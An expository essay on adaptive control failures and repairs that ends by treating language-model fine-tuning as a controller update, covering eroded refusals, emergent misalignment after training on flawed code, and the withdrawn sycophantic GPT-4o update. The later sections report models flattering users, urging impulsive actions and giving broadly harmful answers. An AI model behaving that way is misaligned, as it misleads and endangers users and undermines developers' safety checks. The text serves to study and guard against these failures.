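According to *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025), stability guarantees usually assume a controller that would work from every starting state if the parameters were known. The paper's framework is intended for systems without such a controller. Its guarantees depend on the parameter estimates converging to the true values, so learning and stability are harder to separate in these systems.

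### Three time scales, and two uses for one action

In adaptive control, the closed loop responds to disturbances, the identifier updates its estimates, and the plant itself changes, each on its own time scale. Designers usually want the closed loop to be the fastest and the plant the slowest. For example, an aircraft might recover from a gust in a second, its identifier might take ten seconds to revise an estimate, and burning fuel might change its weight appreciably over an hour.

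If the identifier is as fast as the loop, it may respond to a passing transient as if the plant had changed. If the plant changes as fast as the identifier learns, the estimates are always out of date. A bank has this second problem if it retrains its fraud detector every month while criminals change their methods every week. The scalar proof holds for any $\gamma$, so it doesn't require the identifier to be slower than the loop, but only because its plant has no lags. For more realistic plants, engineers often assume slow adaptation so that they can replace the fast signals with their averages.

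Every control action also affects what the controller can learn. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, named this problem *dual control*. An ideal controller would combine *probing* (acting to learn about the plant) with *caution* (acting gently while uncertain about it).

The two can conflict even in a one-step problem. Suppose the next deviation is $y + bu$ plus noise, where $y$ is the present deviation and $b$ is unknown, with an estimated value $\hat b$ and variance $s^2$. A controller that trusted its estimate would choose $u = -y/\hat b$. The choice that minimizes the expected square of the next deviation is

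$$u = -\frac{\hat b\,y}{\hat b^2 + s^2}.$$

With $\hat b = 1$ and $s = 1$, the correction is half as large. But noise hides the effect of a small correction, so the controller learns less about $b$ and may remain cautious for a long time. A controller that planned more steps ahead might allow a larger error now to learn $b$ sooner.

Calculating the best mixture is rarely practical, though Annaswamy and Fradkov call it the grand goal of the field. According to *Planning to Learn*, most methods that combine adaptation with constrained planning use new information only after it arrives. The paper's method plans ahead for the learning it can guarantee.

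### What the proofs cover when part of the system is a neural network

Adaptive control proves stability for a specified family of changes, usually with few unknown parameters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with unconstrained online learning, because in adaptive control the designer fixes in advance the signal that drives the updates, the stability objective, and the form of the uncertainty. Fine-tuning a large model generally involves none of these. The developer chooses an update that reduces a loss on training examples, and usually has no equation for the plant with which to prove that a Lyapunov function $V$ will decrease.

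Nonlinearity adds to the difficulty caused by the number of weights, because the cancellation in the scalar proof depends on the unknown parameter entering the equations linearly. The weights in a neural network's last layer often enter linearly, and Annaswamy and Fradkov report that many adaptive controllers with neural networks therefore adjust only that layer and keep the others fixed. The weights in the hidden layers enter nonlinearly, so the unwanted terms no longer cancel. Researchers have found substitutes for the cancellation in some special cases, such as functions that are convex in the parameters, but they have few results for training all the layers.

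Recent work combines adaptive control with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Vernade and colleagues used a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, to train a neural network to make a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run. They then stopped training and halved the damping in all six joints, and performance dropped sharply. Adding a fixed low-level controller, which turned the network's outputs into desired joint angles, helped only slightly. When an adaptive law adjusted that controller's damping term, the joints behaved as they had before the change, and the robot could run well again.

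The experiment supports a useful division of labor, since the change affected the joints but not the gait the network had learned. However, it doesn't come with a stability proof. The robot's contact with the ground made the usual tracking error uninformative, so Vernade and colleagues replaced it with the one-step-ahead prediction error. They acknowledge that the replacement loses the guarantees available for linear systems, and that soft actor-critic itself has no convergence guarantee.

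Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, prove more about a simpler system. Their controller first uses a direct adaptive law to stabilize the plant, then injects sine waves to learn the parameters and improves its performance in successive periods. It doesn't need a stabilizing controller to start from, and its stability doesn't depend on the sine waves. They also prove a high-probability bound on *regret*, which measures how much worse the controller performs than one that knew the plant from the beginning. The plant must be linear and unchanging, its state must be fully measurable, and its unknown parameters must satisfy a matching condition and lie within known bounds.

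Neither result covers a neural controller that keeps learning while its plant changes in ways nobody specified. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a similar case, in which engineers train a network thoroughly on one plant and the plant then changes without warning, along with its disturbances or unmodeled dynamics. They expect such a loop to be highly prone to sudden bursts of error, and they say that proving its signals stay bounded is an open problem.

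## How adaptive controllers have failed, and the repairs

Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they knew how to prove them stable. Some failed because their update rules had no stability proof. Others failed despite correct proofs, because those proofs were for a plant simpler than the real one.

### The MIT rule

In the late 1950s Whitaker and his colleagues at MIT developed what became known as the *MIT rule*, with aircraft autopilots in mind. Let $e$ be the gap between the plant's output and the reference model's, and let $\theta$ be a controller setting. The rule moves $\theta$ in whichever direction reduces $e^2$:

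$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}.$$

This looks sensible, and it often works. To see how it can fail, take the plant

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + 2\frac{dy}{dt} + y = bu,$$

where $b$ is unknown. The reference model is the same equation with the command $r$ on the right-hand side, and the controller is $u = \theta r$, so the correct setting is $1/b$. The rule becomes $d\theta/dt = -\gamma e y_m$, where $y_m$ is the model's output and $\gamma$ has absorbed a constant.

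Suppose that $b$ is really 1 and the command is constant. Combining the equations gives

$$\frac{d^3e}{dt^3} + 2\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + \frac{de}{dt} + \gamma r^2 e = 0,$$

which is stable only if $\gamma r^2$ is below 2. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the controller settles when the command is 4. When the command is 5, it oscillates, and the oscillation doubles about every 15 seconds. The plant and the rule are the same in both cases.

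The rule treats $\theta$ as nearly constant while the plant responds. Adaptation proceeds at a rate of about $\gamma r^2$, so a large enough command makes it as fast as the plant, and that assumption fails. Anderson calls the rule's failures unpredictable, and they probably would be to an engineer who had tested only small commands.

In the 1980s Anderson and others explained much of this with *averaging theory*. If adaptation is slow, $\theta$ hardly moves during one cycle of the signals, so its drift depends only on the average of $e\,y_m$. For a sinusoidal command, slow adaptation converges if the real plant's response lags behind the model's by less than a quarter of a cycle. If the lag is larger, adaptation pushes $\theta$ the wrong way, however small $\gamma$ is. Slow adaptation is therefore safe only if the model is roughly right at the frequencies that dominate the signals.

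One repair is to divide the update by $1 + y_m^2$. In the example, the stability condition becomes $\gamma r^2/(1+r^2) < 2$, which holds for every command if $\gamma$ is below 2. The controller then adapts more slowly to large signals. In 1966, Parks made a more fundamental repair by deriving the update from a Lyapunov function. This removes the limit on adaptation speed, but only for plants that meet the proof's structural conditions.

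### Bursting

A controller can also run well for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then recover without anyone touching it. Engineers call this *bursting*. It happens when the signals in steady operation lack the persistent excitation needed to identify some parameters.

Suppose that a plant's next output is $ay + bu$, where both $a$ and $b$ are really 0.5, and the controller should hold the output at 1. It uses estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ and chooses

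$$u = \frac{1 - \hat a y}{\hat b}.$$

Once the output has settled, $y$ and $u$ are both 1 at every step, so the data determine only the sum $a + b$. Noise can move the estimates slowly along the line $\hat a + \hat b = 1$ without causing any noticeable error.

But the line crosses a stability boundary. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the set-point by $0.5 - 0.5\,\hat a/\hat b$, which is zero when the estimates are correct. When $\hat a$ passes 0.75, this factor falls below $-1$ and the loop becomes unstable. At $\hat a = 0.8$ the factor is $-1.5$, so a deviation of 0.01 would exceed 1 within twelve steps if the estimates did not change.

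The oscillation makes $y$ and $u$ vary in different proportions, which gives the identifier the information it lacked to correct its estimates. The loop then becomes stable, the signals settle, and the drift can begin again. A long uneventful test is therefore weak evidence that this kind of controller is safe.

Engineers can prevent bursting by adding a small test signal that keeps the parameters identifiable, but the signal permanently disturbs the output. They can also stop updating the estimates when the data carry too little information. This stops the estimates from drifting, but they may be out of date when conditions change.

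### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, then at MIT, tested the new stability proofs on a plant that was slightly more complicated than the proofs assumed. The designer believes that the plant is $dy/dt = -y + 2u$. In reality, the control signal first passes through fast dynamics that the designer has left out, so that $dy/dt = -y + 2v$ and

$$\frac{d^2v}{dt^2} + 30\frac{dv}{dt} + 229v = 229u.$$

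These dynamics die away about fifteen times as fast as the plant's own, so leaving them out seems reasonable. The reference model is $dy_m/dt = -3y_m + 3r$, and the adaptive controller is

$$u = k_r r - ky, \qquad \frac{dk_r}{dt} = -\gamma er, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma ey.$$

For the simplified plant, $k_r = 1.5$ and $k = 1$ would match the model exactly, and no positive $k$ could cause instability, but the real loop is unstable when $k$ is above about 17.

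When Rohrs and his colleagues applied the command $r = 0.3 + 1.85\sin(16.1t)$, the gains drifted upward until the loop went unstable. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant and the omitted dynamics together delay a signal by half a cycle. This has the same effect as wiring the actuator backwards, so the adaptation law keeps raising $k_r$ when it should lower it.

This command meets the persistent excitation condition, since a constant and a sinusoid are enough to identify two parameters. But the excitation is mostly at a frequency where the designer's model is wrong, so the controller adapts its gains incorrectly. Rohrs and his colleagues also showed that with a constant command, a persistent sinusoidal disturbance could drive the gains up. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence on real plants, which always have some unmodeled dynamics.

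Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and presents it alongside remedies. The sinusoidal command seems an unfair test, because its frequency is more than five times the reference model's rate of response and a designer can filter such commands out. The result about disturbances is harder to dismiss, because designers don't choose disturbances. The counterexample seriously damaged the proofs by showing that they did not cover ordinary hardware, but it did not show that the algorithms were beyond repair.

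### What the robust modifications give up

The scalar controller from the previous section shows both the drift and the usual repairs. Add a steady push $d$ to the plant, so that $dx/dt = ax + u + d$, with $u = -kx$ and $dk/dt = \gamma x^2$ as before. The state now settles near $d/(k-a)$ instead of zero, so $k$ never stops rising. Approximately,

$$(k-a)^3 = 3\gamma d^2 t.$$

With $a = 3$, $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 1$, $k$ grows very slowly. But if the real plant also has two lags of a hundredth of a second each, like the heater discussed earlier, the closed loop becomes unstable when $k$ passes about 188. The controller would work well for around 24 days and then fail.

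A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small. If the controller adapts only when $x$ is larger than 0.1, $k$ stops at 13, but a permanent error of 0.1 remains. The engineer also needs to know how large the disturbances can be, because a disturbance of 20 would raise $k$ to 203 before adaptation stopped.

*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a set the designer has chosen. A cap of 50 on $k$ would keep it well below 188 whatever the disturbance, and would not reduce accuracy while the limit is suitable. But the designer has to know that $a$ will stay below 50. If damage raised $a$ to 60, the cap would keep the controller from reaching any gain that worked.

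*Leakage* pulls the parameters steadily back toward zero or some other default. In the example, the law becomes $dk/dt = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and a push of 1, $k$ settles at about 6.8, so the drift stops without a hard limit.

Leakage, the repair for drift, causes its own form of bursting because the controller loses its learned gain during quiet periods. If there is no push and $x$ starts at 1, the controller quickly brings $x$ almost to zero with a gain of about 6. The gain then leaks away, and in the noiseless equations $x$ jumps to about 1.8 nearly three minutes later, before the gain recovers. The later bursts get smaller, but $x$ eventually settles near 0.17 instead of zero.

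Nguyen's *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* compares this law with the $e_1$ modification, in which the leakage is proportional to the size of the error and so stops when tracking is perfect. Nguyen also proposes a version whose damping depends on the excitation in the signals. He proves that the error stays bounded, but not that it goes to zero when his neural network only approximates the unknown dynamics.

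### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane launched in midair from a B-52 bomber. NASA and the US Air Force made 199 flights with three of them between 1959 and 1968. One, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. The plane broke up on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

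Control surfaces have less effect in the thin air at high altitude, so the controller needs a much higher gain there than lower down. The MH-96 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This method needed no accurate model of the aircraft, but it had no stability proof.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights, in which only two persistent faults affected the controller's performance. In the same report, a pilot rates the adaptive aircraft as vastly superior to the other X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

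But oscillation was an unreliable guide to the right gain. Electrical noise could resemble the start of an instability, so the system cut the gain when the pilot needed it. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose beyond the stable limit. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

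Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timed account of the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe began arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on. Adams changed the mode of his main attitude instrument and rocked the wings for an experiment, and the nose began to drift to the right. He later reported losing his pitch and roll dampers, but ground control kept telling him he looked good.

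Just under four minutes after release, the pilot reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of control effectiveness on the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun. The adaptive gains also oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

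Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. Its adaptive law applies leakage only when the parameters pass a set bound, and it accounts for actuator limits. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

The simulation doesn't support such a strong claim. The 80% loss is an assumption about what the arcing did, and a simple automatic controller stands in for the pilot. The new design also measures more of the aircraft's motion and has a better non-adaptive controller underneath, so the comparison can't show how much the adaptive law contributed. The cited stability proof, by Jang and colleagues, requires commands that vary sufficiently slowly. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, are more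 careful and write of events that "might have led to" the crash.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight to electrical and instrument failures and to the design of the pilot's interface. In their slides, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to management's failure to require environmental testing of the probe. They also think Adams read his attitude instrument as though it were still in its normal mode, and that ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it. A better adaptation law would not have fixed any of these problems.

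They still attribute the final breakup to loads from the adaptive controller's oscillation, and say that Adams could probably have prevented that oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control. Their account seems more complete because it explains both why the aircraft entered the spin and why it broke up afterward. It also fits NASA's description of the controller's known weaknesses.

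### L1 adaptive control

After serious damage, an aircraft may need to adapt within seconds, but fast adaptation can make the control loop unstable if there is even a small delay. Suppose the plant is $dx/dt = -x + u + \theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown constant push. The controller uses its estimate $\hat\theta$ to cancel the push, with $u = -\hat\theta$ and $d\hat\theta/dt = \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ is the adaptation rate. The loop tolerates a delay of about 10 milliseconds when $\gamma = 100$, but only about a tenth of a millisecond when $\gamma = 10{,}000$.

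Cao and Hovakimyan's *L1 adaptive control* addresses this by estimating quickly but acting on the estimate only after a low-pass filter has removed its rapid oscillations. In the example, let $\omega$ be the filter's bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency it lets through. As the estimator becomes very fast, the tolerable delay approaches $\pi/(2\omega)$, which no longer depends on $\gamma$. For $\omega = 10$, that is about 0.16 seconds. Supporters argue that the method separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so an engineer can choose $\omega$ for robustness and adapt as fast as the computer allows.

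Critics, including Ioannou and Annaswamy, have disputed how much of the benefit comes from adaptation. In the same example, the controller approaches

$$u = -\omega x - \omega\int x\,dt$$

as estimation becomes very fast. This is an ordinary fixed controller that acts on present and accumulated error. The filter also has a cost. Nguyen notes that the method no longer preserves the original reference model, and critics argue that the closed loop can therefore track less accurately.

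The two sides partly describe the same fact. If a very fast L1 controller behaves almost like a fixed linear one, its robustness is easier to predict, which is useful in an aircraft. But crediting that robustness to fast learning is then misleading, and a well-tuned fixed controller is a fair comparison. The filter also doesn't remove the need for prior knowledge. If the plant were $dx/dt = ax + u$, the limiting controller would be stable only for $\omega$ above $a$, and unmodeled lags would still set an upper limit on $\omega$.

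### Later flight tests, and the problem of certification

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers many times since the X-15. Nguyen reports that the US Air Force and Boeing tested them on guided bombs, and that NASA flew a neural-network controller on a modified F-15. The F-15 controller combined an approximate inverse of the aircraft's dynamics with a network that adjusted in flight to correct the remaining error.

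In F-15 flights that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007, the crew simulated a jammed tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft became prone to roll oscillations sustained by the pilot's own corrections. Pavlock, Larson and Less later described completed adaptive-control tests on a full-scale F-18 and the precautions taken to limit risk.

Such tests show that adaptive control can work in a real aircraft, but not that accidents will be rare enough for airline service. The X-15-3 had flown 64 times with the MH-96 without a fatal accident. Even if those flights had been independent and equally risky, 64 successes would have justified 95% confidence only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below about 4.6% per flight.

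Certification therefore also relies on analysis, usually of *stability margins*, the extra gain or delay a loop can tolerate. Nguyen calls the lack of a standard way to calculate them for nonlinear adaptive controllers a barrier to certification. The scalar controller shows the difficulty, because its margin changed while its code stayed the same. With the lags included, a gain of 6 could rise about 31-fold before the loop became unstable. After three weeks of drift, the gain could rise by less than 10%.

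If projection keeps $k$ from exceeding 50, the engineer can guarantee that the gain could always rise at least 3.7-fold before the lags caused instability, provided the lags don't change. The engineer must also show separately that 50 is enough to stabilize the aircraft after damage. Nguyen adds that conventional controllers tend to be robust when operated as intended. An adaptive controller therefore has to offer enough benefit in rare emergencies to justify weaker assurance on ordinary flights.

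## Training and fine-tuning as changes to the controller

The adaptive controllers described so far adjusted a few gains, and an engineer could often calculate the value at which a gain became unsafe. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once, and nobody has mapped which combinations are unsafe. The developer knows which examples were used, but fine-tuning may change behavior that has little to do with them.

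### Why training on one task changes another

A neural network uses the same weights for many inputs. This lets it handle inputs it was not trained on, but it also means that training on some inputs changes the output for others. If an assistant instead stored a separate answer for every question, a developer could edit one answer without changing the others.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose a hospital assistant refuses a request when the score

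$$s = w_q q + w_r r$$

is positive. Here $q$ is 1 if the request is a question, and $r$ is 1 if it asks for another patient's records. With $w_q = -1$ and $w_r = 1.5$, an ordinary question scores $-1$ and gets an answer. A question about another patient's records scores 0.5, so the assistant refuses.

The hospital now fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions, all of which it should answer. The usual loss, $\ln(1+e^{s})$, keeps shrinking as the score becomes more negative, so training continues to lower $w_q$ even though the model already answers every question. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_q$ falls below $-1.5$ after 23 steps, and the assistant starts handing over records. No training example mentioned records, and accuracy on the training task was 100% throughout.

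Let $L$ be the loss on the new task and $S$ a loss that measures the old safety property. One training step of size $\eta$ changes $S$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla L$. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, $S$ rises, and training does not correct this because $L$ does not contain $S$.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports such a conflict between safety and task gradients in language models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation. They find that safety behavior is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space, and that fine-tuning disrupts a pathway near the output that turns the model's internal recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. The recognition survives, which would explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals. On either account, a small weight change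 in a sensitive direction can affect safety more than a large change in other directions.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on common instruction datasets could weaken a model's safety training even when the user intended no harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies with the same finding, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends it to models that process sound.

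The size of the effect varies a lot. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on ordinary tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that succeed, on three safety benchmarks. The average rose moderately, from 32.21% to 39.91%. Guo and colleagues describe a steeper loss, in which safety can collapse after 100 benign examples while general ability declines only mildly. A developer who checked only whether the model still worked would probably miss the loss of safety.

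Developers can reduce the damage. In the SafeGene study, adding a reusable adapter, a small set of extra weights, lowered the average attack success rate to 28.44% with almost no change in task accuracy. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data has become common practice. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that later training does not necessarily erase earlier safety training.

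*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that adding an average safety loss to the training objective does not directly control how often safety gets worse. Suppose 100 test prompts each have a safety loss of 0.2. After an update, 90 of them have a loss of 0.05 and ten have a loss of 1. The average loss has fallen to 0.145, but the model now does much worse on ten prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

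The studies above concern a model that stops refusing. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a broader change, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After they fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives their figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the problem was, because nobody had picked those questions for their results.

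In a control experiment, the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect.

Fine-tuning on other kinds of data can also produce misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

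Researchers still disagree about the cause. On the *inference* account, the model already has internal features that represent different kinds of author. Flawed code is evidence of a careless or malicious author, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the features for that kind of author, and those features affect answers on every subject. On the *by-product* account, training moves weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behavior.

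*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests these accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It identifies a small set of directions that existed in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Removing activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding activity along them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the weight updates had almost no effect. These results favor the inference account, though they come from one model.

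Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores afterward. If this holds up, developers might be able to screen for risky updates before making them. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment depends substantially on the judge and threshold used to score the answers, and that a single rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one. For a safety argument, the existence of the effect matters more than its rate, because it means testers cannot test only subjects close to the new training data.

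### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

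For example, suppose the main reward takes three points off a flattering answer, and two new signals each add two. With only one of the new signals, a flattering answer still loses a point overall, but with both it gains a point, so training makes flattery more common.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

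The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

More tests of the same kind would not have caught the sycophancy, because the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people may like sycophantic answers.

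### Certifying a region of weights

A developer might prefer to know before training that no permitted update can break the old property. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one informal attempt at this, SafeLoRA. It compares a model's weights before and after safety training, treats the difference as the "safety" part of weight space, and projects updates onto that part if they stray too far from it. The method needs no extra data or training, but it doesn't come with a proof that the property is preserved.

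Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do offer a proof. They look for a *locally invariant domain*, a connected region $T$ of weight space around the current weights $\theta$ in which every model meets the requirement:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

Here $\phi$ scores the model on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. If $\phi$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the condition limits the average error rate on the old task to $\delta$. A developer can then train on any new data with any algorithm, as long as the final weights are in $T$.

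In practice $T$ is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To check a box, the method uses *interval bound propagation*, which carries ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Suppose a model has weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$ and answers correctly when $w_1 - w_2$ is positive. If each weight may move by at most 0.9, the difference is at least 0.2, so every model in the box is correct. If fine-tuning would move the weights to $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1.5$, which would give a wrong answer, the method clips $w_1$ to its lower limit of 2.1, and the answer remains correct.

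The algorithm searches for a large box by alternating between two steps. It enlarges the box, subject to a penalty if the worst-case error exceeds the limit, then adjusts the strength of that penalty, raising it when the box breaks the limit. The search needs a smooth version of accuracy, but the algorithm certifies the result with true accuracy. It also saves boxes along the way, because the largest ones turned out not to be the most useful. The search tends to give more room to weights that hardly affect the output, and too little to the weights that the next task needs.

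During later training, the method clips the weights back into the box. After each new task, it computes another box and keeps only the overlap, so the guarantees for all earlier tasks still hold. The room for further learning can therefore only shrink, unless the developer keeps some old data and recomputes the boxes.

The certificate also depends on how many test examples support it. With 1,000 independent examples not used to choose the box, the Hoeffding bound requires a margin of about 3.9 percentage points for 95% confidence. A guarantee of 90% accuracy on the old task therefore requires the worst model in the box to score at least 93.9% on those examples. With only 100 examples, the margin is about 12 points.

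Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. One had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, and learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time. Another used ResNet18, a standard image network, and after the first task they trained only the classifier on top. Accuracy was often competitive with methods that offer no guarantee. But in one hard test with digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. This rose to about 73% when they used some data from that task in advance to decide which weights to free. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

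They also report guarantees for hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on large language models. In those experiments, the language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and only a small classifier that took those numbers as input changed. The certificate covers that classifier, so it is not evidence about fine-tuning the language model itself.

### Certified updates for a policy that acts

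Reinforcement learning is harder to certify because changing the *policy* (the rule that chooses actions) also changes which situations the system encounters. A fixed set of test situations may miss the ones that matter after an update. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by covering every situation in which some action is unsafe, including those the current policy never reaches.

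The designer supplies a rule that labels unsafe actions, such as "next to a hole, do not step toward it". The algorithm lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions in each. It then uses interval bounds to find a box of weights in which the policy's top choice is safe in all of these states. It trains on the new task with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method and clips the weights back into the box after every step.

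To search for the box, the algorithm needs a smooth measure of safety. The total probability of the safe actions is smooth, but it can rise even as an unsafe action becomes the policy's top choice. Suppose the policy gives two safe actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe action 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most likely. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this by requiring the safe total to exceed $M/(1+M)$, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With two safe actions, the total must exceed 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/3, so the top choice is safe.

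The method was tested on grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, a simulated agent must cross ice to a goal without falling into holes. The agent first learned one map and then trained on a second map with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs on a 4×4 grid. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a common method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

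| Training on the second map | Hazardous positions on the first map with a safe choice | Safe episodes on the first map | Success on the second map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary policy still chose safely in 88% of the hazardous positions, yet 90% of its episodes were unsafe. One bad choice on the policy's usual route is enough to make most episodes unsafe, so an average over positions can hide a very dangerous policy.

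On an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt's success on the second map fell to 88%, while the methods without a guarantee still reached 100%. SafeAdapt also doesn't preserve ability on the old task. In a second game, in which the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the agent remained safe but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The theorem covers only hazards in the old task, so the agent has to learn about any new holes in the ordinary way, without a certificate.

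### Why language models still depend on testing

The policy network for the 4×4 grid has roughly 5,600 parameters. OpenVLA, a robot-control model, has 7 billion, more than a million times as many. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey that describes OpenVLA, lists certified robustness for robots controlled by such models as an open problem.

Besides computing time, another difficulty is that interval bounds get looser as networks get larger. For example, if a number $h$ lies between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic treats the two terms in $h - h$ as independent and gives a range from $-2$ to 2, even though the result is always zero. A deep network can accumulate this kind of error at every layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers can end up effectively frozen, because even a small permitted change there would make the output bounds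 too wide to prove anything.

The safety property is also harder to state for a language model. SafeAdapt requires a complete list of dangerous states and a policy that always takes its top choice. Nobody can list every harmful conversation, and language models often choose their words partly at random. A developer could instead certify an average over sample conversations, but a guarantee that 99.9% of answers are acceptable allows a thousand bad answers in every million.

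Developers therefore rely on *regression testing*, running the same tests before and after an update to find new failures. As with the 3,000 trials in the first section, a clean result is evidence of a low failure rate only if there are enough tests, and only for inputs like the ones tested.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. So a good result for one fine-tuned model doesn't show that the training procedure is safe. A developer who wants to approve the procedure should run it several times and test each resulting model.

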